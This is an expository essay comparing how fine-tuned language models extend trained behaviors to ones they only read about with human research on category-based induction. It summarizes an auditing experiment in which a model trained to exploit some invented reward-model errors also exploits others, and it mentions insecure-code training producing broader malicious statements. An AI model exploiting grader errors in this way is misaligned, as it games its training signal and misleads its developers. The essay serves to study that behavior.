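# Which Described Behaviors a Language Model Adopts After Training on Some of Them

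## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their behavior from training. Developers can train a model on examples of a behavior, on documents that describe it, or on both. When the documents describe more behaviors than the examples show, the model may also adopt behaviors that were only described.

In one simple case, a model reads many invented articles about reward models, the automatic graders that developers use to train chatbots. According to the articles, these graders give undeservedly high scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to poems followed by a rhymed comment. Researchers then train the model to put chocolate in recipes, even for omelettes. Although they never train it on poems, the model now adds a rhymed comment when someone asks it for a poem.

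The case is a simplified version of the experiment in Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Anthropic made up a long list of grader errors, taught a model about all of them, and trained it to exploit some. The model then also exploited others on the list.

A model that has read about dozens of habits and is then trained on some of them need not adopt all the others, and the choice of training examples may well affect which ones it adopts. Training a model to put chocolate in recipes might make it more likely to adopt another cooking habit than to start rhyming. Training it on a handful of very different habits might lead it to adopt more of the others than training it on the same number of cooking habits. Psychologists have long studied a similar question about people. When people learn a new fact about some kinds of animal, how readily they extend it to another kind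 depends on how similar the known kinds are to it, and on how typical and varied the known kinds are. These findings suggest what to look for in a fine-tuned model. Researchers ran most of the relevant fine-tuning experiments for other reasons, so much of the evidence is indirect.

### The training stages

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text. It receives the beginning of a document, such as a book, news article, piece of code or forum thread, and learns to predict what comes next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that to continue a speech by Barack Obama well, a model needs some internal picture of how he talks and what he wants. They call the characters that a model learns to imitate in this way personas.

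Fine-tuning is any training of a model after pretraining. The simplest kind uses demonstrations, which pair a user's request with a response the developers want. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that response more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, each response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. For chatbots, the scores would ideally come from people, but collecting human ratings is slow and expensive, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, to imitate those ratings and use its scores instead. If the reward model scores chocolate recipes too high, training makes the chatbot more likely to produce them, even if no human wanted them.

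Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the Anthropic experiment on a publicly available model without reinforcement learning. They collected several responses to the same request and trained the model to favor those that exploited the most grader errors over those that exploited the fewest. All of these methods can be called "behavior training", since each uses responses that show the behavior.

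In document training, researchers have a language model write thousands of texts that state some fact or describe some behavior, and then train on these texts as in pretraining, by predicting the next word. The texts contain no request and no model response to copy. Anthropic's documents looked like blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) places this step between pretraining and the usual fine-tuning, which is why some people call it mid-training. Another name is synthetic document fine-tuning. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply models believe facts implanted this way and found that the belief is often, but not always, genuine. A model may also believe something without acting on it. In Anthropic's case, the documents alone did not make the model exploit the errors, and it did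 so only after behavior training.

The described category is the set of behaviors that the documents present as belonging together, here everything that reward models supposedly overrate. Chocolate in recipes is a trained member of the category. The rhymed comment is a described-only member, because the model has read about it but has not been trained to do it. Its adoption rate is the share of responses that show it, among those where it could have appeared, so recipes are not counted when measuring rhymes. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, such as doing whatever graders are thought to reward. A model could adopt one or two described-only members without having such a disposition.

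### Pangolin and City 50337

Researchers knew before the chocolate experiment that descriptions could change behavior. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots with one task each. For example, Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark responds to a country's name with its international calling code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of the seven tasks. They then prompted the model with Pangolin's name and an ordinary question in English, and checked whether it replied in German.

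After training on 300 copies of each chatbot's description, the model performed the right task at most 6% of the time across the seven chatbots. The untrained model did so 2% of the time, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, the figure rose to 17%, but they left open why paraphrasing helps. Models learned to state a chatbot's task much more easily than to perform it. Given enough data, even the smallest models could state the task in response to a new prompt, while success at performing it depended more on model size.

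Some runs also included three extra chatbots, for which the training data contained both descriptions and examples. This is an early form of training some described behaviors and testing the others. The examples helped somewhat, but only when combined with paraphrases. Without them, accuracy stayed at the level of an untrained model. The setup differs from the chocolate case in a way that seems important, because each task belonged to a different chatbot. The examples could teach the model that descriptions of chatbots tend to be accurate, but could hardly teach it that it was the kind of system that does all these things.

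In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues followed document training with reinforcement learning. The prompt asked for a film review, in English, and the reward for a reply *y* was

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y)

where the first term runs from 0 to 1 according to how positive the review is, and the second is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. So German paid far better than enthusiasm, but a model would have to try German to find that out. A model that had read about Pangolin did, and after 500 training steps it answered in German 88% of the time. A control model, trained on the same material minus the Pangolin descriptions, never discovered the bonus and just wrote happier reviews. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does, and here the descriptions seem to have decided what it tried.

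In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) went further by leaving the fact itself out of the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometers away. No training document named the city. The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and use that to answer questions about its country or local food. Across five hidden cities, it named the correct one 56% of the time on average.

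A model might say "Paris" fairly often whatever the question, so to show that it had learned this, the researchers asked the same question with the other code names and used the rate of "Paris" answers as a baseline. The untrained model would have been too easy to beat because it often refused to answer. Treutlein and colleagues still called the ability unreliable, particularly for smaller models and more complicated hidden facts.

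*Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a reading list by a researcher who worked on both projects, presents the 2023 papers as foundational work on weaker models that is still useful for its experimental designs. The low success rates in those papers are weak evidence of what a current model would do.

Researchers usually call the phenomenon out-of-context reasoning, but they define it differently. Berglund and colleagues, who took "out-of-context" from earlier work by Krasheninnikov and others, used the term for cases where a training document influences the response to a prompt even though the link between the two is far from obvious. Evans defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the context window, the text available to the model as it responds. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*,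 define it as the ability to deduce implications by associating concepts, even ones without a causal link, and argue that this one mechanism produces both good generalizations and false ones.

"Reasoning" may also be too strong a word. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined the internals of models fine-tuned on the hidden-city task and a few similar tasks. In many cases, fine-tuning had done little more than add one fixed vector to the model's internal activity, which pushed the model toward a concept it already had. "Out-of-context generalization" is a more cautious term for a change in behavior that draws on information from training documents that are not in the prompt. It covers the chocolate case without assuming a particular process inside the model.

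### What corresponds to what

The psychological work concerns property induction, which is judging whether a property known to hold for some categories also holds for another. In *Category-based induction*, Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues (1990) studied arguments such as "Grizzly bears love onions. Therefore, all bears love onions." The premise covers the known case, and the conclusion covers the case being judged. They call an argument strong to the extent that believing the premise leads people to believe the conclusion. The conclusion can also be about another single kind, such as polar bears, which more closely matches training a model on one habit and testing it on another.

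| Induction | Example | Fine-tuning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | Grizzly bears | Trained member | Chocolate in recipes |
| Conclusion | Polar bears | Described-only member | Rhymed comments after poems |
| Property | Loves onions | "This model does it" | "This model does it" |
| Superordinate category | Bears | Described category | Whatever reward models supposedly overrate |

The version about all bears has a counterpart too. It corresponds to asking whether the model has acquired the whole disposition.

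### Where the correspondence is weak

A person in an induction experiment reports a belief, typically by rating how likely the conclusion is. Researchers testing a model instead count how often it shows a behavior. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026), for example, sampled a hundred responses per behavior and had another model judge whether each one showed it. What a model says and what it does can differ. The Pangolin models recited descriptions that they failed to act on, and a model might similarly rate an extension as perfectly plausible but not make it.

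The premises also differ. An experimenter tells people that grizzlies love onions. In fine-tuning, researchers make the premise true by changing the model, weakly or strongly, and then study how that same model generalizes from it.

Psychologists often choose properties about which people have no prior opinion, such as having sesamoid bones, which someone might extend from Dobermanns to German shepherds. *Similarity, plausibility, and judgments of probability* calls such properties "blank" and argues that people reason differently about properties that are not blank. Behaviors are seldom blank, since an ordinary chatbot will sometimes recommend a film or rhyme without special training. An adoption rate therefore means little without the rate before training. The most useful comparison is a model given the same behavior training without the documents, because training on one habit can shift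 others by itself.

The described category is also unusual because its members may be linked only by what is written about reward models. Bears share anatomy and ancestry whatever anyone writes about them, but chocolate in recipes and rhymes after poems may have no such connection. Anthropic wanted this, because if nothing else links the habits, any spread from some to others has to depend on what the model believes about reward models. That is a good argument, but it requires the habits to be unrelated in every other respect, which one can doubt. Many of them look like additions nobody asked for, and a model could learn a general tendency to make such additions without any beliefs about reward models.

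The meaning of "similar" also becomes unclear. The two habits have very different subject matter, but the documents describe them as closely related. Documents can even put the same behavior into different categories, which nobody can do with bears. Li and colleagues trained two models on identical statements of preference about cheese. Beforehand, one model was trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. The first model came to favor cheaper things in areas like art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

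Finally, judging a person's character may be a better human parallel than reasoning about birds and mammals. Someone who watches a dinner guest praise the soup, the curtains and the children will infer what sort of person the guest is, and expect praise for the host's political opinions too. Marks and colleagues think fine-tuning works in much the same way, in that training on a response makes the model more like the sort of character who would give it. They use this idea to explain why models that learn to write insecure code sometimes go on to express a wish to harm people, since a person who does one is more likely to do the other. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the broader bad behavior does not appear, presumably because following a request is not a sign of malice. People who generalize from grizzly bears to polar bears have no similar need to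 consider who prompted the behavior.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, but it can favor different training examples from the account based on how people reason about animals such as bears. If a model extends behaviors the way people extend properties of animals, training on a typical example should generalize most widely, and the typical chocolate recipe is a cake. If the model is inferring a character, a chocolate cake recipe is nearly useless because anyone might put chocolate in a cake, and training on a chocolate omelette recipe would generalize far more.

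## How people extend a property from known cases to new ones

The idea that a typical example generalizes most widely comes from an experiment in Rips (1975), *Inductive judgments about natural categories*. Students imagined a small island on which every member of one species had a new contagious disease, then estimated what proportion of several other species had it too. For example, they might estimate how many of the dogs were sick if all the rabbits were. Rips ran three experiments with 404 undergraduates in total.

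He also needed to know how similar people thought the animals were to each other, so he used multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that turns similarity ratings into a map on which similar things lie close together. The map also included the category, such as "mammal", so he could measure how typical an animal was by its distance from its category.

Similarity and typicality both predicted the students' estimates. In *Properties of inductive reasoning*, a review of 25 years of such research, Heit (2000) reports that students made stronger inferences from rabbits to dogs than from rabbits to bears, and from bluejays to other birds than from geese to other birds. The two factors contributed separately, so the bluejays' similarity to the other birds did not fully explain their advantage.

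The typicality of the species in the conclusion had no detectable effect. Other things being equal, students were as willing to believe that geese had the disease as that bluejays did. Several studies with children gave the same result. But later experiments that matched the conclusions for similarity to the premise found a small preference for typical species, so the effect is probably weak rather than absent.

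Rips explained the role of typical premises by proposing that people expect an unfamiliar property to follow the pattern of properties they know better. Bluejays have a lot in common with other birds, so a newly discovered property of bluejays is probably common among birds. A new property of geese could more easily be peculiar to them, because geese have less in common with other birds.

A "typical" member of a category can be either the average one or the ideal one, and the two can differ. The ideal diet food might have no calories, for example, while the average one has some. *Reevaluating the determinants of category-based induction* reports experiments on natural and artificial categories in which people drew the strongest inferences from the average member, even when an ideal member represented the category best. This matters for a category like "whatever reward models overrate", where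 the most blatant grader error may come to mind first but be far from average.

### Robins, penguins and hamsters

Osherson and colleagues used blank properties, which students have no prior opinions about, such as secreting uric acid crystals. A disease would work less well, because people know things about how diseases spread. A student might expect foxes to catch a disease from rabbits because foxes eat rabbits, regardless of how similar the two animals are. If students find one argument about a blank property stronger than another, the reason is presumably the animals that the arguments mention.

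In the first study, 80 students read pairs of arguments and chose the stronger one in each. The arrow in the table means "therefore".

| What differs | More popular argument | Less popular argument | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality of the premise | Robins → all birds | Penguins → all birds | 73 to 7 |
| Diversity of the premises | Hippos and hamsters → all mammals | Hippos and rhinos → all mammals | 59 to 21 |
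| Similarity to the conclusion | Robins and bluejays → sparrows | Robins and bluejays → geese | 76 to 4 |
| Breadth of the conclusion | Robins → all birds | Robins → ostriches | 52 to 28 |
| Direction | Mice → bats | Bats → mice | 41 to 39 |

Osherson and colleagues use similarity and coverage to explain how people extend a property to new cases. Similarity is how much the known cases resemble the new one. Coverage is how closely, on average, each member of a category resembles the known case most like it, where the category is the smallest one that includes both the known cases and the new one. In *A Relevance Theory of Induction*, Medin, Coley and colleagues illustrate coverage with crows and blackbirds, which cover the category of birds poorly because any bird that resembles one also resembles the other. If ducks replace the blackbirds, then geese, swans and pelicans also resemble a known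 case. But two very different known cases can still cover a category poorly. Penguins and hummingbirds have little in common, and most other birds don't closely resemble either.

People who learn that robins have a property may judge it more probable that all birds have it than that ostriches do. This is a mistake, because ostriches are birds and the claim about all birds cannot be the more probable one. Osherson and colleagues call it the inclusion fallacy. It makes sense if people judge by similarity, because a robin is much more like their general idea of a bird than like an ostrich. Steven Sloman found a related error in arguments that are logically certain. People thought that a property of all animals supported a conclusion about mammals better than one about reptiles. Reminding people that one category includes the other, for instance that all sparrows are animals, can prevent such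 errors.

An extra premise can also weaken an argument. Students preferred an argument to the same argument with an added premise from outside the category, by 68 to 12. Similarly, people are less convinced that bees need magnesium to reproduce when told that flies and orangutans do than when told only that flies do. Osherson and colleagues think that mentioning orangutans makes people consider animals in general rather than insects, and flies are much less typical of animals than of insects.

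The evidence that the direction of an argument matters is weaker. Mice are more typical mammals than bats, so if typical premises help and typical conclusions do not, an argument from mice to bats should be stronger than the reverse. The first study found almost no difference. In a second study, the instructions stressed that one argument always gives a better reason than the other, even if the difference is small, and 40 of the 60 students chose the argument from mice to bats. Susan Carey found a clearer asymmetry in young children, who readily concluded that dogs have a spleen after hearing that people do, but were much less willing to reason from dogs to people. Heit suggests that young children think of humans as very typical animals.

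### Labels, properties and explanations

How far people generalize from a single case also depends on how alike they expect the members of a category to be in the property concerned, a factor the experiments so far leave out. In 1983, Nisbett and colleagues asked students about another imaginary island. Students told that one sample of a substance called floridium conducted electricity expected nearly all floridium to do so. They were reluctant to generalize about obesity from one obese member of a people called the Barratos, but became more willing when told about 3 or 20. For skin color, one person was enough.

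People also distinguish between looking alike and belonging to the same category. Gelman and Markman tested children aged four and up with pictures in which the two conflicted. A blackbird looks more like a bat than like a flamingo, but children who learned an unfamiliar fact about the blackbird's insides tended to extend it to the flamingo. In a later study of two-year-olds by Gelman and Coley, a shared label such as "bird" was critical, and a shared temporary state such as being wet did not substitute for it. Appearance still has some influence, and some psychologists think that young children mostly go by looks. If labels do matter this much, the name that documents give to a set of behaviors may matter as much as any resemblance between the behaviors.

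People rely on different similarities when they generalize different properties. Heit and Rubinstein found that for an anatomical property, a liver with two chambers, people made stronger inferences from chickens to hawks than from tigers to hawks. For a preference for feeding at night, the order reversed, presumably because tigers and hawks both hunt. Ross and Murphy found a similar pattern with foods, which can belong to more than one group. A bagel, for example, is both a bread and a breakfast food. People generalized biochemical properties to other foods of the same kind, but they generalized properties related to how people use a food to foods for the same occasion, so no single similarity score between two foods could predict both results.

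Judgments of similarity also vary between groups of people. The Itza' Maya, who live in the Guatemalan rainforest and know its animals well, consider foxes more like cats than dogs, while American students think the opposite. Accordingly, the Itza' were more likely to extend a property of foxes to cats, and the students to dogs. This suggests that fine-tuning experiments should measure how similar behaviors are in the model, since a researcher's judgment of which ones are alike may not match.

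When a property is not blank, people look for an explanation of why the known case has it. People find it more believable that German shepherds can bite through barbed wire when told that poodles can than when told that Dobermans can. Dobermans are more similar to German shepherds, but if even a poodle can do it, a German shepherd surely can. Sloman found that arguments are stronger when the same explanation fits both premise and conclusion. For example, many ex-convicts and many war veterans might work as bodyguards because they are tough and know how to fight. If many in both groups are unemployed, the reasons are probably different, so the argument from one group to the other is weaker.

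A chocolate omelette, like the poodle, calls for an explanation in a way that a chocolate cake does not, and the documents about reward models offer one that applies equally to rhymes. Heit suggests that diversity alone could explain the dog example. People may already believe that Rottweilers can bite through wire, so the poodle adds a very different case to what they know, while the Doberman adds almost the same case again. Likewise, if a model already puts chocolate in cakes, training on omelettes adds variety. If training on omelettes then led to broader generalization than training on cakes, that would not show that the model was inferring a character, because the same effect of diversity could explain it.

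### When varied evidence does not help

The diversity effect is especially relevant to fine-tuning because a developer can choose how varied the training examples are. American students use diversity when they look for evidence as well as when they judge it. In an experiment by López, students who knew that lions had some property could test one more animal to find out whether all mammals had it. They consistently preferred a dissimilar animal, such as goats, to a similar one, such as leopards. Korean students also show the effect, for categories of animals and of people.

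When Carey told six-year-olds that dogs and bees had some property, the children extended it to other mammals and insects, as if reasoning from each animal separately, whereas adults extended it to animals in general. López and colleagues found that the diversity of the known cases had no effect on five-year-olds' conclusions. Nine-year-olds considered diversity when drawing conclusions about all animals, but not about one kind, such as kangaroos. Later experiments found that adults also use diversity less reliably for conclusions about a single kind.

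Children do better with more familiar material. Heit and Hahn showed children pictures of a girl playing with three very different dolls and of another girl playing with three Barbies, and asked which girl would like to play with a new kind of doll. On this and similar questions, five- to eight-year-olds picked the person with the varied collection 74% of the time. *Children Prefer Diverse Samples For Inductive Reasoning In The Social Domain* (2016) tested 65 children aged five to seven on animals and people, and on biological properties and toy preferences. It concludes that children who ignore diversity are able to use it, but have beliefs about the particular category and property that make it seem unimportant. The doll experiment is closer to the fine-tuning case than most of this research, since the children were predicting what someone would do from a sample of what she had done.

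Adults who know a lot about a subject often ignore diversity too. The Itza' showed no diversity effect when reasoning about diseases of animals and plants, and sometimes preferred the less varied evidence, because they thought about how a disease would spread. They did use diversity when deciding how to check several bags of corn. Most preferred checking one cob from each of two bags to checking two from the same bag. Medin and colleagues describe an American tree expert who heard that river birches had one disease and judged that it would spread to all trees, because river birches are notoriously susceptible and "if one gets it they all get it." Asked next about gingkos, he again chose their disease as the more likely to spread, this time because gingkos are so resistant that anything able to infect them must be powerful. He felt he had contradicted himself, but both answers make sensible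 use of what he knew.

Medin and colleagues think that people who hear a premise ask why someone chose that case. If the case is a skunk, the property might be related to stripes or to a strong smell. People may then settle on stripes if the conclusion is about zebras, or on smell if it is about onions. Varied premises can therefore make people less willing to generalize if the premises share a conspicuous trait. Penguins and polar bears are not closely related, but both live in the cold, so someone who hears that they have the same property may doubt that animals from warmer places have it.

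To test this, the researchers had students in the United States, Australia and Belgium rate arguments from 1 to 9. As predicted, arguments with less diverse premises were rated higher on average than arguments whose more diverse premises shared a conspicuous trait (4.70 against 4.37). The difference was small and did not appear for every item. It also depends on how diversity is measured. The researchers had relied on a separate group's judgments of which pairs were more similar overall. When British students later rated many of the same pairs, they considered penguins and polar bears more alike than penguins and eagles. By their ratings, the penguin and polar bear are the less diverse pair, so the supposed exception is an ordinary diversity effect.

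Another result of Medin and colleagues avoids this problem. Students rated an argument from brown bears to buffalo higher than one from brown bears, polar bears and grizzly bears to buffalo. Across items of this type, the average rating fell from 5.17 to 4.63 when the researchers added premises that shared a trait with the original premise but not with the conclusion. When explaining their ratings, students mentioned that trait 57% of the time after several premises and 9% after one. They apparently concluded from the additional examples that the property belonged only to bears. A model trained on chocolate in ten kinds of dessert might similarly learn a narrower habit than one trained on a single kind.

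Whether people generalize more readily from diverse examples depends on how they think the examples were chosen. In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) asked 184 people to judge arguments with three premises each. Some arguments used diverse examples, such as dogs, rats and whales as evidence about all mammals, and others used less diverse ones, such as rabbits, raccoons and squirrels. The diverse and less diverse examples were equally typical on average. Half the participants read that someone had deliberately chosen the examples to show the variety of living things with the property. The others read that a student had opened a book at random pages and written down whatever was there.

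People gave an average rating of 5.08 out of 7 when the premises were diverse and 4.48 when they were not, which confirms that people generalize more from diverse examples (the diversity effect). The effect was smaller among people who believed that the examples were random. A helpful person who knew that all mammals had the property would probably not have picked rabbits, raccoons and squirrels, so a deliberately chosen narrow set suggests a narrow property, while a random set may be narrow by coincidence. So people generalized more on average when they thought the examples were random (a mean rating of 5.23) than when they thought someone had chosen them (4.33). Even among people who believed that someone had chosen the examples, about 30% showed little or no diversity effect.

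It is unclear which group a language model should resemble. Developers choose training examples deliberately, but they usually don't tell the model how they chose them. Fine-tuning also repeats the same few behaviors many times, while most of these experiments mention each kind of animal once. Xie, Navarro and Hayes (2020) distinguish between adding new kinds of case and adding more examples of the same kind. Earlier work had shown that adding new kinds can increase generalization to the wider category, but this does not imply that a thousand chocolate recipes would have the same effect as a thousand different kinds of case.

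### Predictions for a fine-tuned model

If models extend trained behaviors the way people extend properties, the findings suggest the following predictions. Each assumes that everything else about the training stays the same.

- A model should more often adopt described-only behaviors that are similar to the trained ones.
- Training on an average member of the described category should spread to more of the category than training on an odd one.
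- Among described-only behaviors that are equally similar to the trained ones, the more typical should have little or no advantage.
- Training on a typical behavior should increase adoption of an odd one more than the reverse. The human evidence for this is weak.
- Training on more members of the category should increase adoption of the rest, unless the additional members share a narrower trait, such as all being about dessert.
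- For a fixed number of trained members, a more varied set should lead to higher average adoption across the category. The advantage is less certain for any single described-only behavior.
- If the varied behaviors have some other conspicuous trait in common, such as adding a remark at the end of a response, adoption should be concentrated among behaviors that share it.
- Adding a trained behavior from outside the described category should reduce adoption within it.
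- A category that the documents present as uniform should need fewer trained members than one they present as a mixed collection.
- A behavior that the documents place in the same category as the trained one should be more common than a behavior that merely looks similar.
- The relevant kind of similarity should depend on what the model has learned. If it has learned to exploit graders, behaviors that graders supposedly overrate should spread, and if it has learned to like chocolate, other food habits should.
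- Training on a behavior that an ordinary model would rarely show, such as putting chocolate in omelettes, should spread further than training on one that needs no special explanation.
- A model may agree that it has the general disposition and still fail to show an unusual member of the category, much as people accept a claim about all birds more readily than one about ostriches.

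## Formal accounts of induction and what they predict for a fine-tuned model

These predictions come from separate experiments, so they don't show how much each factor matters or what happens when two factors conflict. Answering those questions requires a formula. Heit lists eight results that a model of induction should explain, including the effects of similarity, typicality and diversity, and psychologists have several models that explain most of them. The models usually make the same predictions about robins and penguins, but their predictions differ for some choices a developer might face, such as whether to train a second behavior that closely resembles the first.

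An invented example shows where the accounts differ. Suppose documents describe seven habits of a chatbot. Two concern code, such as adding needless comments, two concern foreign languages, and two concern advice. The seventh is an outlier, such as never using the number thirteen. Similarity is 1 between a habit and itself, 0.8 between the two habits in a pair, 0.2 between habits from different pairs, and 0.1 between the outlier and any other habit. Researchers train the chatbot on one or two of the habits and want to know how likely it is to adopt an advice habit they left out.

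### Similarity and coverage

Osherson and colleagues combined their two ideas in what they call the similarity-coverage model:

strength = a × (highest similarity of any premise to the conclusion) + (1 − a) × coverage

The weight on similarity, a, is between 0 and 1. Coverage is the average similarity between each member of the smallest category containing the premises and the conclusion and the premise most similar to that member. If the conclusion is about a whole category, such as all birds, the similarity term equals coverage, so the argument's strength does too.

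After training on one code habit, the seven similarities are 1, 0.8, 0.2 four times, and 0.1, so the coverage, which is their mean, is 0.386. Training on the outlier alone gives a lower coverage, 0.229, which is the typicality effect. Training on both code habits gives 0.414, hardly more than training on one, because the second was already well covered. Training on a code habit and a language habit gives 0.586, because the language habit covers itself and its partner, which the code habit covered poorly.

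With a = 0.5, the strength for an advice habit is 0.293 after one code habit, 0.307 after both code habits, and 0.393 after a code habit and a language habit. The similarity term is the same in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from coverage.

Training on the outlier and one code habit gives an odder result. Coverage is 0.514, and the strength for an advice habit rises to 0.357. This is a larger gain than the second code habit brings, even though the outlier is less similar to advice than the code habits are. The outlier raises the strength only because it belongs to the category and now counts as covered, which may not be a good reason to expect the model to adopt the advice habits.

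Under this formula, an extra premise can also weaken an argument. Suppose the researchers add a trained behavior from outside the list, and the smallest category containing everything now has fourteen members, with the seven new ones at a similarity of 0.1 to everything else. The strength for an advice habit falls from 0.293 to 0.254 because there is now a larger category to cover.

The predicted strength therefore depends heavily on which categories the learner recognizes. If "code habits" is a category, the strength of the inference from one code habit to the other is 0.85. If the only category is the full list of seven, it is 0.593. Experimenters can ask people how they group animals, but nobody knows in advance how a language model groups its habits.

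### Shared features

Steven Sloman did without categories altogether in a model that he published in full in 1993. Sloman and Wisniewski (1992), in *Extending the Domain of a Feature-based Model of Property Induction*, describe it as a very small neural network. Each input stands for a feature, such as "has feathers", and the single output stands for the new property. When the network learns that a premise P has the property, it strengthens the links from P's features to the property:

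new wᵢ = wᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) × (1 − s(P)) × fᵢ(P)

Here wᵢ is the weight of the link from feature i, fᵢ(P) is the extent to which P has that feature, and s(P) is how strongly the network already expected P to have the property. The strength of a conclusion C is then

s(C) = (sum of wᵢ × fᵢ(C)) / (sum of fᵢ(C)²)

If features are simply present or absent, the strength after one premise is the share of the conclusion's features that the premise also has.

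To apply this to the seven habits, we can give each one ten features. Two habits in the same pair share eight features, habits from different pairs share two, and the outlier shares one with every other habit. The feature common to all seven might be that reward models supposedly overrate the habit. Code and advice habits share a second feature, such as making the answer longer, and language and advice habits share a different second feature.

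After training on one code habit, the strength for an advice habit is 0.2. Adding the second code habit leaves it at 0.2, because the second shares no features with advice that the first didn't. Adding a language habit raises it to 0.28, because that habit does share a new feature with advice. Adding the outlier has no effect, even though it is very different from the code habit, because the only feature it shares with advice is already linked to the property.

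People also seem to generalize less from outliers. *Category-based induction in conceptual spaces* (Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors, 2020) cites Sloman's example that a property shared by German shepherds and elephants seems more likely to hold for moles than one shared by German shepherds and blue whales, which are extremely atypical mammals. A developer who wants a disposition to spread might therefore do better to train on behaviors that differ from one another but are each fairly ordinary.

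Sloman's model explains the effect of direction differently. Reversing an argument leaves the numerator unchanged, but the denominator depends on how many features the conclusion has. People often find the argument from tigers to buffaloes stronger than its reverse, and in one set of ratings buffaloes had fewer or weaker features. In fine-tuning, this would mean that a model adopts a thinly described behavior more easily than a richly described one. That seems unlikely, because a language model needs enough information about a behavior to perform it. In the Pangolin experiments, varied descriptions helped.

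Sloman and Wisniewski say the model explains 11 of 12 known results. It cannot explain why extra premises sometimes weaken an argument, because the weights in its network can only rise. Sloman and Wisniewski suggest letting the weights decay a little with each new premise. Correlations between the model's predictions and people's ratings ranged from 0.59 to 0.97 across five data sets.

They also tested the model on properties that, like most of a chatbot's habits, are not blank. They asked 48 students questions such as how likely Siamese cats are to hate salted peanuts if collies do. Students know what hating peanuts means but have trouble explaining why a collie would. Arguments were still stronger when the animals were more similar. After controlling for how likely each conclusion seemed beforehand, the correlation between similarity and argument strength was 0.43 for properties that students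 had trouble explaining and 0.40 for those they could usually explain.

### Competing hypotheses

On a Bayesian account, a learner considers several hypotheses about which cases have a property and shifts belief toward those that fit the evidence. In Heit's 1998 version, the hypotheses come from properties the learner already knows. Someone judging whether sheep share a property of cows would consider how many known properties of cows also hold for sheep. If eight out of ten do, the strength of the inference is 0.8. Medin and colleagues point out that this easily explains why people reason differently about anatomy and feeding habits, since they can consult different known properties in each case.

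Another version adds the size principle, which favors the narrowest hypothesis that fits. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to compare people with language models on a game about numbers from 1 to 100. Given 2 and 8 as examples of a secret rule, "powers of two" is a better guess than "even numbers". Both fit, but if the rule were "even numbers", it would be a coincidence that both examples were powers of two. Formally,

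P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) × (1 / size of h)ⁿ

for every hypothesis h that contains all n examples, and zero for the rest. P(h) is how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand.

Suppose a learner finds two hypotheses about the chatbot equally plausible: "code habits", which covers two habits, and "all seven". If the first example is a code habit, its likelihood is 1/2 under "code habits" and 1/7 under "all seven", so the probability of "all seven" falls to 0.22. A second code habit changes the likelihoods to 1/4 and 1/49 and lowers that probability to 0.08, so the learner expects the advice habits less. If the second example is instead a language habit or the outlier, only "all seven" remains possible.

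The table gives the results for an advice habit. The three scales are not comparable, so only the changes within a column matter.

| Trained habits | Similarity and coverage | Shared features | Bayesian, with size principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code habit | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Both code habits | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Code and language | 0.39 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Code and outlier | 0.36 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

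All three models predict more spread to advice from the code and language pair than from the two code habits, so comparing only those could confirm the diversity effect but not show which model is right. Comparing one code habit with two would be more informative. Adding the second habit slightly increases the predicted spread to advice in the first model, leaves it unchanged in Sloman's, and reduces it in the Bayesian model. Training on the outlier would distinguish Sloman's model from the other two.

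The experiment in which extra bears weakened an argument about buffalo gives some support for the narrowing. The similarity-coverage model doesn't explain this result, because in that model an extra premise can weaken an argument only if it brings in a broader category, and adding two more bears doesn't do that. But additional premises usually make people more willing to generalize.

The Bayesian prediction is also less firm than the table suggests, because it depends on which hypotheses the learner considers. The certainty in the last two rows disappears if the learner also considers a hypothesis between the table's two. For example, it might group code and foreign-language habits as "habits about languages", counting both Python and French as languages. If this third hypothesis starts out as plausible as the others, the probability of "all seven" is only 0.25 after the learner sees a code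 habit and a language habit.

A second code habit does not always make the learner generalize more narrowly. The learner might also consider the hypothesis that the chatbot has only the one habit it has shown. If this hypothesis has the same prior probability as each of the two original ones, the second code habit lowers the probability of "all seven" only from 0.087 to 0.075. If its prior probability is twice as high, the probability of "all seven" rises from 0.054 to 0.075, because the second habit rules out the one-habit hypothesis. A developer who saw a model generalize more broadly after a second similar behavior was added could therefore not conclude that the model was ignoring the size principle.

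The size principle also assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the true category. If someone picked them for another reason and they turned out to have the property, every hypothesis that fits should keep its relative weight. "All seven" would then stay at 0.5 after either one or two code habits. Heit's version works this way. In the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, people judged the same examples differently depending on how someone had supposedly chosen them, which suggests that people can reason either way.

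Applying the size principle to a language model also requires deciding what counts as an example. If each training response counts, ten responses with code habits reduce the probability of "all seven" to about four in a million, and fine-tuning often uses thousands of responses. A model that followed the principle this way would almost never adopt an unrelated habit. But the model trained on chocolate recipes and other grader errors did adopt habits that its training data only described, so a language model either does not treat each response as a separate example or follows the size principle weakly, if at all.

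### Looking for a reason

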